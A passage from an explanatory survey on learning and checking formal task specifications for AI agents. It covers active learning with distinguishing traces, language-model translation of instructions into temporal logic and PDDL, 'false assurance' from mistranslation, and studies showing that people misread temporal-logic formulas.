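Roy and Huang tested the algorithm on 36 target formulas. For 20 of them, the learner could query any sequence of events, or trace. The other 16 belonged to four small simulated environments, including an office and a taxi service, where it could query only traces that were possible. Each run began with ten random traces. When the learner compared the hypothesis with every rival, it identified the target in every run. On average, it needed 6.2 further queries when it could query any trace and 2.5 in the environments.

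These numbers are small, given that the learner generated up to 5.1 million candidate formulas in a run. If each answer eliminated half of the candidates, 23 answers would reduce 5.1 million to one, and many of the candidates were different ways of writing the same requirement. Computing time and memory limited the method more than the number of questions the teacher had to answer. Runs with the largest targets, which had seven symbols, took about eight seconds when the learner considered formulas of up to eight symbols. When Roy and Huang raised the maximum to nine symbols, one run generated 31.4 million formulas, took 70 seconds and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

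Stopping early made the results much less reliable. In one version, the learner stopped if none of the three highest-ranked rivals led to a question. Depending on the ranking method, it identified the target in 64 to 100 of 100 unrestricted runs, and in 40 to 64 of 80 runs in the environments. The three rivals were often rewordings of the hypothesis, so the learner stopped while real alternatives remained.

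When the learner used hints to restrict its search, correct hints saved up to 16% of the queries, but wrong hints could exclude the target. With wrong hints about the general type of requirement, successes fell to 74 of 100 unrestricted runs and 43 of 80 runs in the environments, even though the learner compared every rival. Using hints only to decide which rivals to compare first was safer, because wrong hints then never prevented the learner from finding the target.

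The teacher in all these experiments was a program that checked each trace against the target formula, so its labels were always correct and consistent. Roy and Huang leave studying human teachers and wrong labels to future work.

### Teaching a robot to set a table

Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, tested a related method with people. They extended Bayesian specification inference, which builds a task specification from templates, so that the robot could ask questions after a few demonstrations. It asks by performing the task in a way that may be wrong, and the person says whether the result is acceptable.

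The robot chooses the performance whose acceptability it is least sure about. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.7 to "place the bowl, and never place the fork", and 0.3 to the same task with the extra rule that the plate must come before the bowl. Placing the plate and then the bowl would be uninformative, because it is acceptable under both specifications. Placing only the bowl would reveal whether the extra rule applies.

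Fifteen people taught the robot in person, not counting three excluded because of a hardware failure, and twelve taught it remotely because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each participant gave two demonstrations, answered three questions and then watched three test runs. Twenty-one taught a task in which the robot had to place the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order, and the fork and knife at any time. The other six taught a task in which the dinner plate had to come before the bowl, the fork and knife were optional, and the small plate had to stay off the table.

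The robot set the table correctly in every test run. Shah and colleagues measured how similar the learned specifications were to the true one by dividing the number of clauses they shared by the number that appeared in either, so a perfect match scores 1. The median score was 0.87 for the first task, 0.78 for the second and 0.83 overall. The robot's most probable formula was exactly right for 14 of the 21 participants who taught the first task, but for only two of the six who taught the second.

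So in 11 of 27 cases the robot behaved correctly in every test although its most probable formula was wrong. This is possible because the robot tries to satisfy many candidate formulas at once. If a formula wrongly requires the fork to be placed before the knife, the robot can follow that rule and still set the table properly. The error would show only if the unnecessary rule interfered with the task, or if someone used the formula to judge another robot's work.

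The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the questions helped people teach better than further demonstrations would have. The evidence for that comes from simulations, which used 200 randomly chosen tasks for each number of questions from one to six. The learner that asked questions ended up closer to the true specification than one that received the same number of extra demonstrations. The learner with only demonstrations was about as confident but less accurate, possibly because repeated demonstrations strengthened its belief in rules that didn't exist.

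### What the guarantees promise

Roy and Huang prove that their learner will find a formula equivalent to the target if the target is in the hypothesis class, every label is correct, and the learner compares all rivals and always finds a distinguishing trace where one exists. A user may have no way of knowing whether the first two conditions hold. In the main experiments, the size limit on formulas was one symbol more than the size of the target, but a user who can't write the formula won't know how long it is. If the limit is too low, the learner may return a smaller formula that happens to fit all the labels. A single wrong label makes the learner permanently discard the correct formula.

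When the learner works in an environment, the guarantee covers only the traces possible there. In the simulated taxi service, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually have the passenger on board and later deliver them" are equivalent, because the taxi can't deliver someone it hasn't picked up. The learner can therefore return either formula. Not having to distinguish them reduces the number of questions, but it weakens one of the main arguments for specifications, that they stay correct when the environment changes. If a new version of the simulator let the taxi register a delivery without a passenger, only the second formula would reject the false delivery.

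The proven limit on the number of questions is far higher than the number the experiments needed. In the worst case, each answer eliminates only one possible meaning, so the learner may need almost as many questions as the class has distinct specifications. In Angluin's example, the target is a single unknown string of n binary digits. Every wrong guess rules out just one string, so a learner using membership queries may need 2^n − 1 of them, which is over a million for 20 digits. A prohibition on one arbitrary sequence of 20 actions would be similarly hard to find. Limiting the size of formulas avoids this problem by excluding such prohibitions from the hypothesis class, but then the learner could not learn one even if the user wanted it.

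The optional test at the end of the algorithm comes with a different guarantee, which doesn't require the target to be in the hypothesis class. It is of a kind called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. The learner fixes its formula, draws P fresh traces at random from a chosen distribution, and asks the teacher to label them. The formula's error ε is the probability that it gets a trace from this distribution wrong. The probability that it passes all P tests is

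(1 − ε)^P ≤ e^(−εP)

A formula that is wrong on 5% of traces passes all 60 tests with probability 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, and a formula with a higher error is less likely to pass. This is what 95% confidence that the error is below 5% means.

A formula with an error rate far below 5% can still permit a disaster. Suppose the learned formula permits the agent to erase the backups, and this happens in one of every 10,000 traces from the test distribution. If the formula makes no other mistakes, it will pass 60 tests 99.4% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 labels, and below one in a million, about three million.

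Roy and Huang tested the formulas from the version of the learner that compared only three rivals, which had produced many wrong answers. On unrestricted traces, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In the environments, where the test traces came from agents acting at random, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests exposed 21. The formulas that escaped detection were wrong on at most an estimated 0.2% of those traces, so the statistical guarantee held even though the formulas were not equivalent to the targets.

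The distribution also matters because a trained agent doesn't act at random. If erasing the backups is the quickest way to free disk space, an agent trained to free space will do it much more often than one typing random commands. An error that was very rare in testing could then become common.

Distinguishing traces are better suited to finding rare disasters, because the learner searches for disagreements between candidates however unlikely they are. If one candidate forbids erasing the backups and another permits it, the learner can construct a trace in which the agent erases them and ask the user about it. No real backups have to be erased, and a single correct answer rules out one of the two candidates. However, this works only if the labelling function has a proposition that records the erasure. Otherwise, the trace will look the same to the user as a harmless one, and the learner will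 never ask about the erasure.

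## Turning written instructions into specifications

The company with the untidy servers may already have written down its most important rule. If its handbook says "never delete a file without backing it up first", a language model can turn that sentence into a formula in seconds, without logs or labels. The formula is useful only if it means the same thing as the sentence.

Language models write specifications in three main kinds of formal language:

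- *Temporal logic* states which traces are acceptable. For a single file, the handbook's rule is (¬delete U backup) ∨ G ¬delete, which means that the agent doesn't delete the file until it has backed it up, or never deletes it.
- *Planning languages* describe a problem for a *planner*, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The standard one is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file gives the available actions and their effects, and a problem file gives the objects, the starting situation and the goal. The acceptable traces are those that reach the goal. Researchers usually supply the domain file and have the model write the problem file.
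- *Code contracts* state what must be true before or after a piece of code runs. A contract for a delete function could require a copy of the file to exist before the function starts.

Earlier translators needed special training. *DeepSTL* (He, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) trained a neural network to translate English into signal temporal logic. The researchers had to generate the training sentences from a grammar because few requirements were publicly available in both English and logic. A general-purpose language model often needs only a few examples in its prompt.

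### Translating phrase by phrase

A user who gets a wrong formula back from a model may not know which part to fix. Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *nl2spec*, address this by having the model translate each phrase separately and show its work. The process has five steps:

1. The user enters a requirement in English. In one example, two grants, g0 and g1, must never be active together until a condition, a, allows it.
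2. The tool puts the sentence into a prompt that explains the temporal operators and gives two worked examples. Each example splits a sentence into phrases, translates the phrases, and combines the results.
3. The model imitates the examples. Here it returns G ((¬(g0 ∧ g1)) U a), along with *sub-translations* such as "do not hold at the same time" for ¬(g0 ∧ g1). The tool asks several times, displays the most common answer, and uses the level of agreement as a confidence score.
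4. The user edits, deletes or adds sub-translations.
5. The tool adds the user's sub-translations to the prompt and asks again, until the user approves the formula.

In one case, the model translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G (a ∧ b), which requires both to hold at every step. Changing the sub-translation of "b holds as well" to "→ b" was enough to get G (a → b).

Five experts wrote 36 test sentences that they expected to be difficult. The 2022 version of OpenAI's Codex translated 16 of them correctly at the first attempt and 31 after up to three rounds of editing. Cosler and colleagues did the editing themselves and had the experts' formulas to aim at, so the second result is what a user could achieve if they can recognise a wrong sub-translation. Good sub-translations also helped without a human editor. Bloom, a weaker model, failed on 11 sentences that Codex got right, but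 it solved four of them when given Codex's sub-translations.

### One sentence, several formulas

At least nine of the 36 sentences were ambiguous, and everyday instructions are no less ambiguous. One example is "after entering the room, lock the door". Let *enter* be true at any step when the robot enters the room, and *lock* at any step when it locks the door.

**G (enter → X F lock).** "Every time the robot enters, it locks the door at some later step."

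**F (enter ∧ X F lock).** "At some point the robot enters, and it locks the door at some later step."

The following trace separates them:

{enter}, {lock}, ∅, {enter}

If the robot enters the room, locks the door, comes out and goes back in, the second formula accepts the trace because the first visit was enough. The first formula rejects it because the robot doesn't lock the door again after going back in. A robot that never enters the room satisfies the first formula vacuously and violates the second. The first formula is probably the right reading of a standing order to a night-time cleaning robot, and the second is probably the right reading of an errand.

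The sentence also leaves the timing open. G (enter → X lock) requires the robot to lock the door at the next step, so it rejects {enter}, ∅, {lock}, which both formulas above accept. Models make this kind of mistake with real requirements. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes an aerospace requirement for which GPT-4o wrote a formula that wrongly required the system to set an output immediately on entering a mode. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of the study's 112 requirements, which came from two aerospace systems.

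Sometimes the writer of an instruction means something that readers would not expect. One of the experts in the *nl2spec* study wrote "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps" and meant that b holds at the same step as a or the one after. The model's translation required b to hold exactly two steps later, and another reader might expect b to hold at both of the next two steps. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) includes sentences such as "Every agent can prevent a breach". This could mean that each agent can prevent some breach, possibly a different one for each agent, or that there is one breach that every agent can prevent. When a sentence has two genuine readings, the paper's data set counts both formulas as correct. This is fair to the translator, but an engineer still has to choose which one the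 system will follow.

### Valid syntax and preserved meaning

A translation can fail by breaking the rules of the formal language, as "G → lock" does, or by being well formed but meaning the wrong thing. A parser detects the first kind of failure from the output alone. To detect the second, researchers need a trusted reference translation.

Two specifications can be written differently and mean the same thing, as G ¬lava and ¬F lava do, so comparing their text is not enough. For temporal logic, programs such as Spot check whether the two formulas accept exactly the same traces. For PDDL, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) converts each problem file into a graph of objects and the facts that connect them. It adds any goal facts that the stated ones imply, then looks for a pairing of the objects that makes the two graphs identical. So "block 1 on block 2" matches "block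 A on block B" if everything else corresponds.

As an intermediate test, many studies of PDDL have checked whether a planner can solve the generated problem. This is a weak test of meaning, because a file that omits half the goal is usually easier to solve than the correct one.

Tools that enforce the grammar of a formal language mostly fix the first kind of failure. *LTLGuard* (2026) combines such a tool with relevant examples and other aids. With the small model Mistral-7B, it increased the share of valid formulas from 10.0% to 92.8%, but the share with the right meaning only from 7.1% to 38.5%. The remaining errors can be hard to see. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a formula that looked like a correct "if this happens, then that follows" rule but was true in the wrong circumstances. The same study found that a requirement's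 apparent complexity did not reliably predict how hard it was to translate. For example, every model correctly translated one requirement that the study had rated hard.

### What the 24.8% figure measured

Dantas and colleagues report that 24.8% to 34.2% of translations kept their meaning. Both figures come from *Planetarium*, and each is one model's score. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 24.8% without examples in the prompt, although 96.1% of its files were valid and a planner could solve 94.4%. Gemma 2 27B, a 2024 open-weight model, scored 34.2% after Zuo and colleagues trained it on the task.

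Many of the failures came from the models adding object types that the supplied domain files didn't use, apparently because other versions of the same puzzles do use them. This error had little to do with understanding English, and scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored it.

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on about 60 *Planetarium* problems. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the same models on temporal logic. The table shows results from first attempts. The two ends of each range come from prompts with and without examples.

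| Model | Test | Same meaning as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | *Planetarium* | 24.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B, trained on the task (2024) | *Planetarium* | 34.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (2025) | *Planetarium* sample | 18–40% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | *Planetarium* sample | 93–97% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | *Planetarium* sample | 97–98% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | randomly generated temporal logic | 63–67% |
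| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | randomly generated temporal logic | 68–69% |

The old figure therefore no longer describes what models can do on this benchmark. The prompt in the newer study included an instruction to follow the supplied domain file, which may have prevented some of the earlier errors. But GPT-4.1 mini received the same instruction and still did badly, so most of the improvement probably comes from the models.

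*Planetarium* is also an easy test by now. Its three domains involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles, and its descriptions come from templates. On problems that also involve time or numerical quantities, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 produced files that passed every automatic check 93% to 100% of the time after repairs, but only 7% to 25% had the same structure as the reference. The true share of correct files is probably higher, because the structural comparison is strict. On the *Planetarium* sample, only 77% of Claude Opus 4.7's final files matched the reference structure in a run where all of them had the right meaning. Some of the mismatches are real errors, though, such as leaving out the quantity that the plan should minimise.

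The temporal-logic results may also understate how well models translate ordinary instructions. Bayat and colleagues generated formulas at random, with up to 80 symbols and ten propositions, and accuracy fell as the formulas grew. People rarely want anything so complex. Of the 130 specifications that He and colleagues collected from papers and industrial documents, 112 were rules that begin with "always", many of them quite simple. Some apparent translation errors also came from the benchmark's English, which language models had paraphrased from the original descriptions. After inspecting the paraphrases that no tested model could translate, Bayat and colleagues rewrote 29% of all paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points.

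Neither benchmark provides much information about the sort of instruction the company would give its agent. Dantas and colleagues report that no study in their survey achieved an error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks.

### False assurance

Suppose a model translates the handbook's rule as

G (delete → F backup)

which requires a backup at the same step as each deletion or at some later step. The agent deletes a file and then runs the backup command, which has nothing left to copy. Its trace, {delete}, {backup}, satisfies the formula. If the agent always behaves like this, a verifier can prove that it never violates its specification, and the proof will be valid.

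The company would then receive a report that found no violations, just as it would if the formula were right and the agent had kept its files safe. The verifier doesn't take the handbook as input, so none of its checks can reveal the mistranslation, and a more powerful verifier would prove the same wrong statement. Dantas and colleagues call this *false assurance*. They argue that the quality of the translation, rather than the power of the verifier, limits how far anyone can trust the process.

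A formula that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strict, because it causes no complaints until somebody needs a missing file. If the model had instead required a fresh backup at the step immediately before each deletion, a monitor enforcing the formula would have blocked harmless deletions, and the administrators would soon have complained.

### Finding out what the author meant

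Only the author of an instruction knows what it was supposed to mean. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) treats this as the central problem for AI-written software. Intent formalization means turning what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check, ranging from a few example tests to complete descriptions from which other software can generate correct code. Lahiri argues that the main bottleneck is confirming that a specification matches what the user wants.

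His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader would return [1, 2, 3, 4], and another would drop both 2s and return [1, 3, 4]. A model has to pick one reading, and the code looks equally professional either way.

One remedy is to ask the user about examples. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, has a language model write several programs for the same request and looks for inputs that give different outputs. If the request is to find the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. An answer of "no" shows that the result shouldn't contain repeats, so TiCoder discards the programs that keep them. In a small study using benchmark problems, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it.

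The same approach works for traces. If a model's candidate translations of the backup rule include both the correct formula and G (delete → F backup), software can find a run on which they disagree, {delete}, {backup}, and ask the company whether it is acceptable. Roy and Huang's distinguishing traces use the same idea, except that here a language model supplies the candidates. Using a model avoids a great deal of enumeration, but unlike enumeration, it can produce candidates that all share one misreading. The software then finds no disagreement about that misreading to raise with the company.

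Tests with known answers can also expose a weak specification. Lahiri calls a specification *sound* if it accepts correct behaviour and *complete* if it rejects incorrect behaviour. To test completeness, software changes the output of a correct example and checks whether the specification rejects the new output. One GPT-4 specification for the shared-elements task required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it accepts the correct answer [2, 3], but it also accepts an empty list, which has no elements to break the rule. Changing "if an element is in the result, it is in both lists" to "an element is in the result if and only if it is in both lists" fixed the problem. The method can only detect errors that resemble the altered outputs, so someone has to anticipate likely mistakes.

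*Back-translation* turns the formula into English again for the user to approve. The system that Bayat and colleagues built does this with fixed rules, which would translate the faulty backup formula roughly as "always, if delete holds, then eventually backup holds". A user who reads this carefully can see that the order is wrong. A language model adds a friendlier explanation, but the user's approval applies only to the rule-based sentence. This is sensible because a model asked to explain a formula might describe the instruction it was given instead of the formula it wrote. The accuracy figures in the table above don't include this check by the user, so they don't measure how many errors it would catch.

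Having a second model do the checking would be cheaper but may be unreliable. Rosa and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as a critic that compared each PDDL file with its description, then inspected 24 of its verdicts by hand. The critic had accepted three of the seven files that misrepresented the task and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. In one set of problems, a repair process that relied partly on this critic reduced the share of files matching the reference from 67% to 57%.

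Stronger models aren't necessarily better judges of translations. When Aruta and colleagues compared model judges with human experts, the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B agreed with the experts most closely. The strongest proprietary models were the least reliable because they rejected too many faithful translations, including some of their own. Rejecting a faithful translation wastes effort but is less dangerous than approving a bad formula.

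### L\*LM: combining instructions with demonstrations

Written instructions often leave out things that demonstrations would show, and vice versa. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) combines the two and tests the combination on a version of the grid robot. The written instruction is to reach a charger and avoid lava, but its writer forgot to mention drying off. In two demonstrations, the robot slips into water and visits a drying tile before it recharges.

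When the researchers asked a language model to write out the whole automaton, the result had little to do with the task. L\*LM therefore asks it only membership queries, such as whether it is acceptable to visit water and then a charger. The model can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". The process repeats four steps:

1. The learner finds two of the smallest automata that agree with all the labels so far.
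2. It finds a trace that one accepts and the other rejects, and asks the model about it. If the model is unsure, the learner ignores the answer and tries another question.
3. After a fixed number of questions, the learner passes its best automaton to DISS, the search method that looks for surprising moves in demonstrations.
4. DISS guesses from the detour to the drying tile that the direct route was unacceptable, and gives the learner this guess as a new label.

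The language model can thus answer questions that the instruction covers, and the demonstrations supply some of what the instruction leaves out. Without questions to the model, the search never found an automaton that scored as well as the true one within the allotted rounds. Results improved with more questions. Many runs then recovered the true automaton exactly, while others found one nearly indistinguishable from it on that grid. Even when the instruction included the drying rule, the search needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations, so the text alone wasn't enough for this model.

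Allowing "unsure" clearly helped. Without that option, the model often reasoned that the answer was uncertain but gave a definite one anyway, which put unjustified rules into the automaton. The researchers also tried L\* as the learner. It did no better than the method above and sometimes much worse, because it asked more minor questions and the model could answer any of them wrongly. L\* also cannot use "unsure", so they had to count it as "no".

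These results come from one task on one grid, with Mixtral-8x7B, a model now well behind the best. Its answers could be shallow, as a sample dialogue in the paper shows. The full instruction included the rule "If blue is visited, then you must visit green before yellow", where blue is water, green is a drying tile and yellow is a charger. Read strictly, this forbids the robot to recharge first and get wet later. The model accepted such a run after checking only that it contained a charger. That was the right answer under the intended rule, but the model reached it without applying the rule.

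Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that a model might also fill in a forgotten rule from general knowledge, such as that lava is dangerous or that wet things need drying. They expect this to go wrong when the real rule is subtle or counter-intuitive, and rely on demonstrations to correct it. That works only if the demonstrations include a relevant situation. If neither the company's instructions nor its logs bear on erasing the backups, a model that answers "unsure" adds no evidence, and the smallest automaton that fits the remaining evidence may well permit erasing them.

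## Whether people can check a learned specification

Premise 4 is that people can tell whether a learned specification is what they meant. Researchers often take this for granted because temporal logic is reputed to be easy to interpret. Roy and Huang introduce it as a "compact and interpretable language" for stating requirements. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a paper on translating English into temporal logic, gives the usual reason. English is ambiguous, whereas a formal language has well-defined syntax and semantics, so people can analyse a specification rigorously.

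Each symbol in a formula has an exact meaning, unlike a weight in a neural network, but someone who knows what every symbol means may still be unable to predict which traces the whole formula accepts. For example, one published formula requires that if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then v_y is at least 3.31 from time 473 to 490, and that otherwise y drops below 10.54 at some time between 473 and 491. Each part is clear, but most readers would struggle to say what the system is allowed to do.

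Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) use that formula as an example in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*. They looked for evidence that people can interpret formal specifications, and found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed this. Three cited social-science research in support, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues then tested it themselves on 62 adults. Some were volunteers from the general public, and others came from research groups in formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases from a set of 60. A case consisted of a small grid, set up for a game of capture the flag, and a specification in signal temporal logic that constrained the blue team's movements. To win, blue had to bring a flag home while avoiding the red agents, which never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

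- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- The specification is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- The specification is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses.

The specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols. Participants saw them as formulas, indented English text, or decision trees.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would have scored 33%, and answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the 60 specifications were valid.

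More often than not, participants approved both valid specifications and those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This bias towards approval is dangerous because it lets through specifications that permit harm.

Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. People who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better, though the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who knew the most about formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

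Siu and colleagues don't apply these percentages directly to real robots. The participants were new to the task, and a wrong answer cost them only 67 cents in lost pay. Experienced reviewers might do better. Siu and colleagues cite Rick Vinter's research on Z, another formal language, which found that years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training did. But the game was much simpler than most real settings, and "winning" had an exact definition, which a user's intentions often lack. The experiment is strong evidence that defined symbols are not enough to make a specification easy to check, but weaker evidence about how well trained reviewers with good tools would do.

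### Asking people to show their work

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. Fifty-five people each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. This time the blue robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Before answering, two of the three groups had to draw traces that satisfied the specification. They had to draw three winning traces to answer "valid" or one losing trace to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, software rejected any trace that broke the specification.

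| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Judged the specification only | 62% ± 13% |
| Drew traces without feedback | 66% ± 16% |
| Drew traces with feedback | 67% ± 16% |

The groups did not differ significantly, and overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%. That is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but not clearly an improvement on the earlier 45%, because there were now only two possible answers. Drawing traces roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. These results exclude eight people who gave up.

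In the group without feedback, 34% of the traces broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. Even three winning traces that satisfy a specification don't prove that it is valid, because a single losing one would make it invalid. Participants who wrongly approved an invalid specification had often drawn traces that satisfied it. One participant took a better approach, imagining a robot that was trying to get caught and checking whether the specification would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such edge cases, or having software find them.

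In the follow-up, valid and invalid specifications were about equally hard to judge, so the tendency to approve in the first experiment may depend on how researchers set up the task. Hurley and colleagues also wrote the follow-up's specifications in grid coordinates because rules such as "always stay more than two squares from a hostile player" would have made the task trivial. A learned formula with well-chosen propositions, such as *lava* and *charger*, may be much easier to check than these results suggest.

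### Common misreadings

People make mistakes with even short formulas that have simple propositions. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested two groups of students, one of 57 and one of 11, and 29 researchers who had encountered temporal logic before. The researchers got 15% of their translations from formulas into English wrong, and the two groups of students got 23% and 24% wrong. All three groups did worse when translating from English into formulas. The researchers got 28% wrong, and both groups of students got 47% wrong.

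A later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, included 24 people recruited through a research symposium on finite-trace logics such as LTLf. They described 20% of formulas wrongly and wrote 34% wrongly, although some may have rushed. The table shows the main misreadings from the two studies, with coloured lights as propositions. Each trace satisfies either the formula or the misreading, but not both.

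| Formula | Misreading | Trace | Formula's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| red U blue | Blue need never come on | {red}, {red} | rejects |
| red U blue | Red must go off when blue comes on | {red}, {red, blue} | accepts |
| red → X X X red | The rule applies at every step, as if it began with G | ∅, {red}, ∅, ∅, ∅ | accepts |
| red | Red comes on at some point, as if it began with F | ∅, {red} | rejects |
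| G (red → blue) | Blue comes on one step after red | {red}, {blue} | rejects |
| X X red | Red is on now and for the next two steps | ∅, ∅, {red} | accepts |
| F (red ∧ X G ¬red) | Red is on exactly once | {red}, {red}, ∅ | accepts |

The first misreading was especially common. About half of the 57 students made it, as did nine of the 11 in the last group. This mistake would lead a reviewer to approve the short version of the robot's drying rule, G (water → (¬charger U dryer)), without noticing that the formula always requires the robot to dry off after getting wet.

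Errors like these add up in longer specifications. If a reader misunderstands one clause in five, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of reading all ten clauses of a ten-clause specification correctly is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

Practice may help. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor that uses this research to write its multiple-choice questions. Its roughly 254 users got 23% of 2,261 questions wrong, most often by assuming an "always" that wasn't there.

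Some results are more encouraging. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested a tool for searching a driving agent's behaviour with queries based on LTLf. Participants without training in logic were good at reading and writing the queries, although some ignored the constraints on what happened between the start and end of the behaviour. Their task was easier than reviewing a specification, because a reviewer has to consider everything the specification permits, not just find some behaviour that matches.

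In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated machine-written program specifications about as highly as the reference ones, both for helping them understand the program and for capturing what it was meant to do. High ratings are weak evidence that readers could predict what a specification allows, because ratings measure opinion, and in the capture-the-flag experiment people's confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right.

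### Automatic checks

Software can find some mistakes without a human reader. When Greenman and colleagues asked people to write a formula for a blue light that starts on and then alternates, a few wrote G (blue ∧ X ¬blue). This requires the light to be on at every step and off at the next one. No trace can satisfy it, so a check for contradictions would reject it.

The formula G (red → X (¬red ∧ X red)) passes that check. But each red light requires another red light two steps later, so a finite trace satisfies the formula only if the light is never red. A check for vacuous satisfaction would catch this.

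The last formula in the table passes both checks. It is consistent, and the red light comes on in the traces that satisfy it, but it doesn't mean "exactly once". Greenman and colleagues point out that a formula can pass such checks and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic. The faulty backup rule G (delete → F backup) also passes both checks.

Tools could check for common misreadings. Greenman and colleagues suggest reporting which trace lengths a formula accepts, and warning users when "always" appears inside the left half of an "until". Such warnings cover only mistakes researchers have already catalogued.

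Another option is to formalise a request several times and see whether the results agree. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a programming task for which a language model wrote specifications in two formal languages. The specifications within each language mostly agreed, but those in one language usually treated an empty word differently from those in the other. Anyone who used only one language would have seen strong agreement and missed the ambiguity. Comparing the languages revealed it, but only the user could say which treatment was intended.

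### Letting people judge examples

People who find formulas difficult may find it easier to judge individual traces. In the finite-trace study, respondents who already knew temporal logic made mistakes on only 2% to 8% of questions about whether a trace satisfied a formula, compared with 20% to 27% for beginners. Someone reviewing their own requirement can compare the trace with what they want, without reading the formula. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate robots' behaviour, human verdicts are the labels closest to the intended task, but they are expensive to collect.

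Prasad, Austen and colleagues built a tool called PICK around this idea. A language model turns the user's English into several candidate formulas. The user then judges traces that distinguish the candidates until one remains or the tool reports that none fits.

Prasad and colleagues report that PICK worked significantly better than showing users the candidate formulas. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), a presentation of this research, reports that people with almost no knowledge of temporal logic used PICK by classifying traces. They had to classify a median of 8 traces when there were three candidates, 10 when there were seven, and 13 when there were nine. That is manageable for one requirement, but a long specification could need hundreds of classifications. Prasad and colleagues warn that too many questions tire users and lead to mistakes.

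This evidence matters because many studies of similar methods replace the user with a program. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also asks about a concrete case that distinguishes two candidate specifications, but in its experiments, software with access to the correct specification gave the answers. Roy and Huang also used a program as the teacher. Such experiments show how many answers a method needs, but not whether people would answer correctly.

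Examples also help people who write formulas themselves. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that generates behaviours satisfying a draft formula, so that its writer can look for unintended ones. The researchers used the tool to correct their own formulas for dangerous traffic situations, and found it useful despite their background in logic. They did not compare using the tool with working without it.

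The choice of examples determines which mistakes a reviewer can find. Someone who sees only typical traces is likely to approve a specification that permits a rare disaster. Traces on which the candidate specifications disagree reveal more, but they can expose a mistake shared by all the candidates only by chance, while testing some other difference. PICK could then report that no candidate fits.

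Users may also be unsure what they want. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025) studied rules for arranging objects in a box. They report that specifications inferred from people's arrangements captured their intentions better than the specifications people gave directly. So a learned rule that differs from what a user says they want is not always wrong.

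### Pedagogic demonstrations

A system could show people a few runs that make its specification as clear as possible, instead of asking questions. In the 2022 thesis, Vazquez-Chanlatte calls these *pedagogic demonstrations*. An ordinary demonstration of the grid robot's task might go straight to a charger and reveal nothing about the drying rule. Pedagogic demonstrations would include one run in which the robot slips into water and dries off before recharging, and another in which it stays out of the water and skips the drying tile. Together, the two runs suggest that the robot needs to dry off only after getting wet.

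The algorithm chooses demonstrations by simulating a learner. It looks for runs that make the true specification φ as probable as possible in the learner's eyes:

Pr(teacher shows these runs | φ) ∝ Pr(learner infers φ | these runs)

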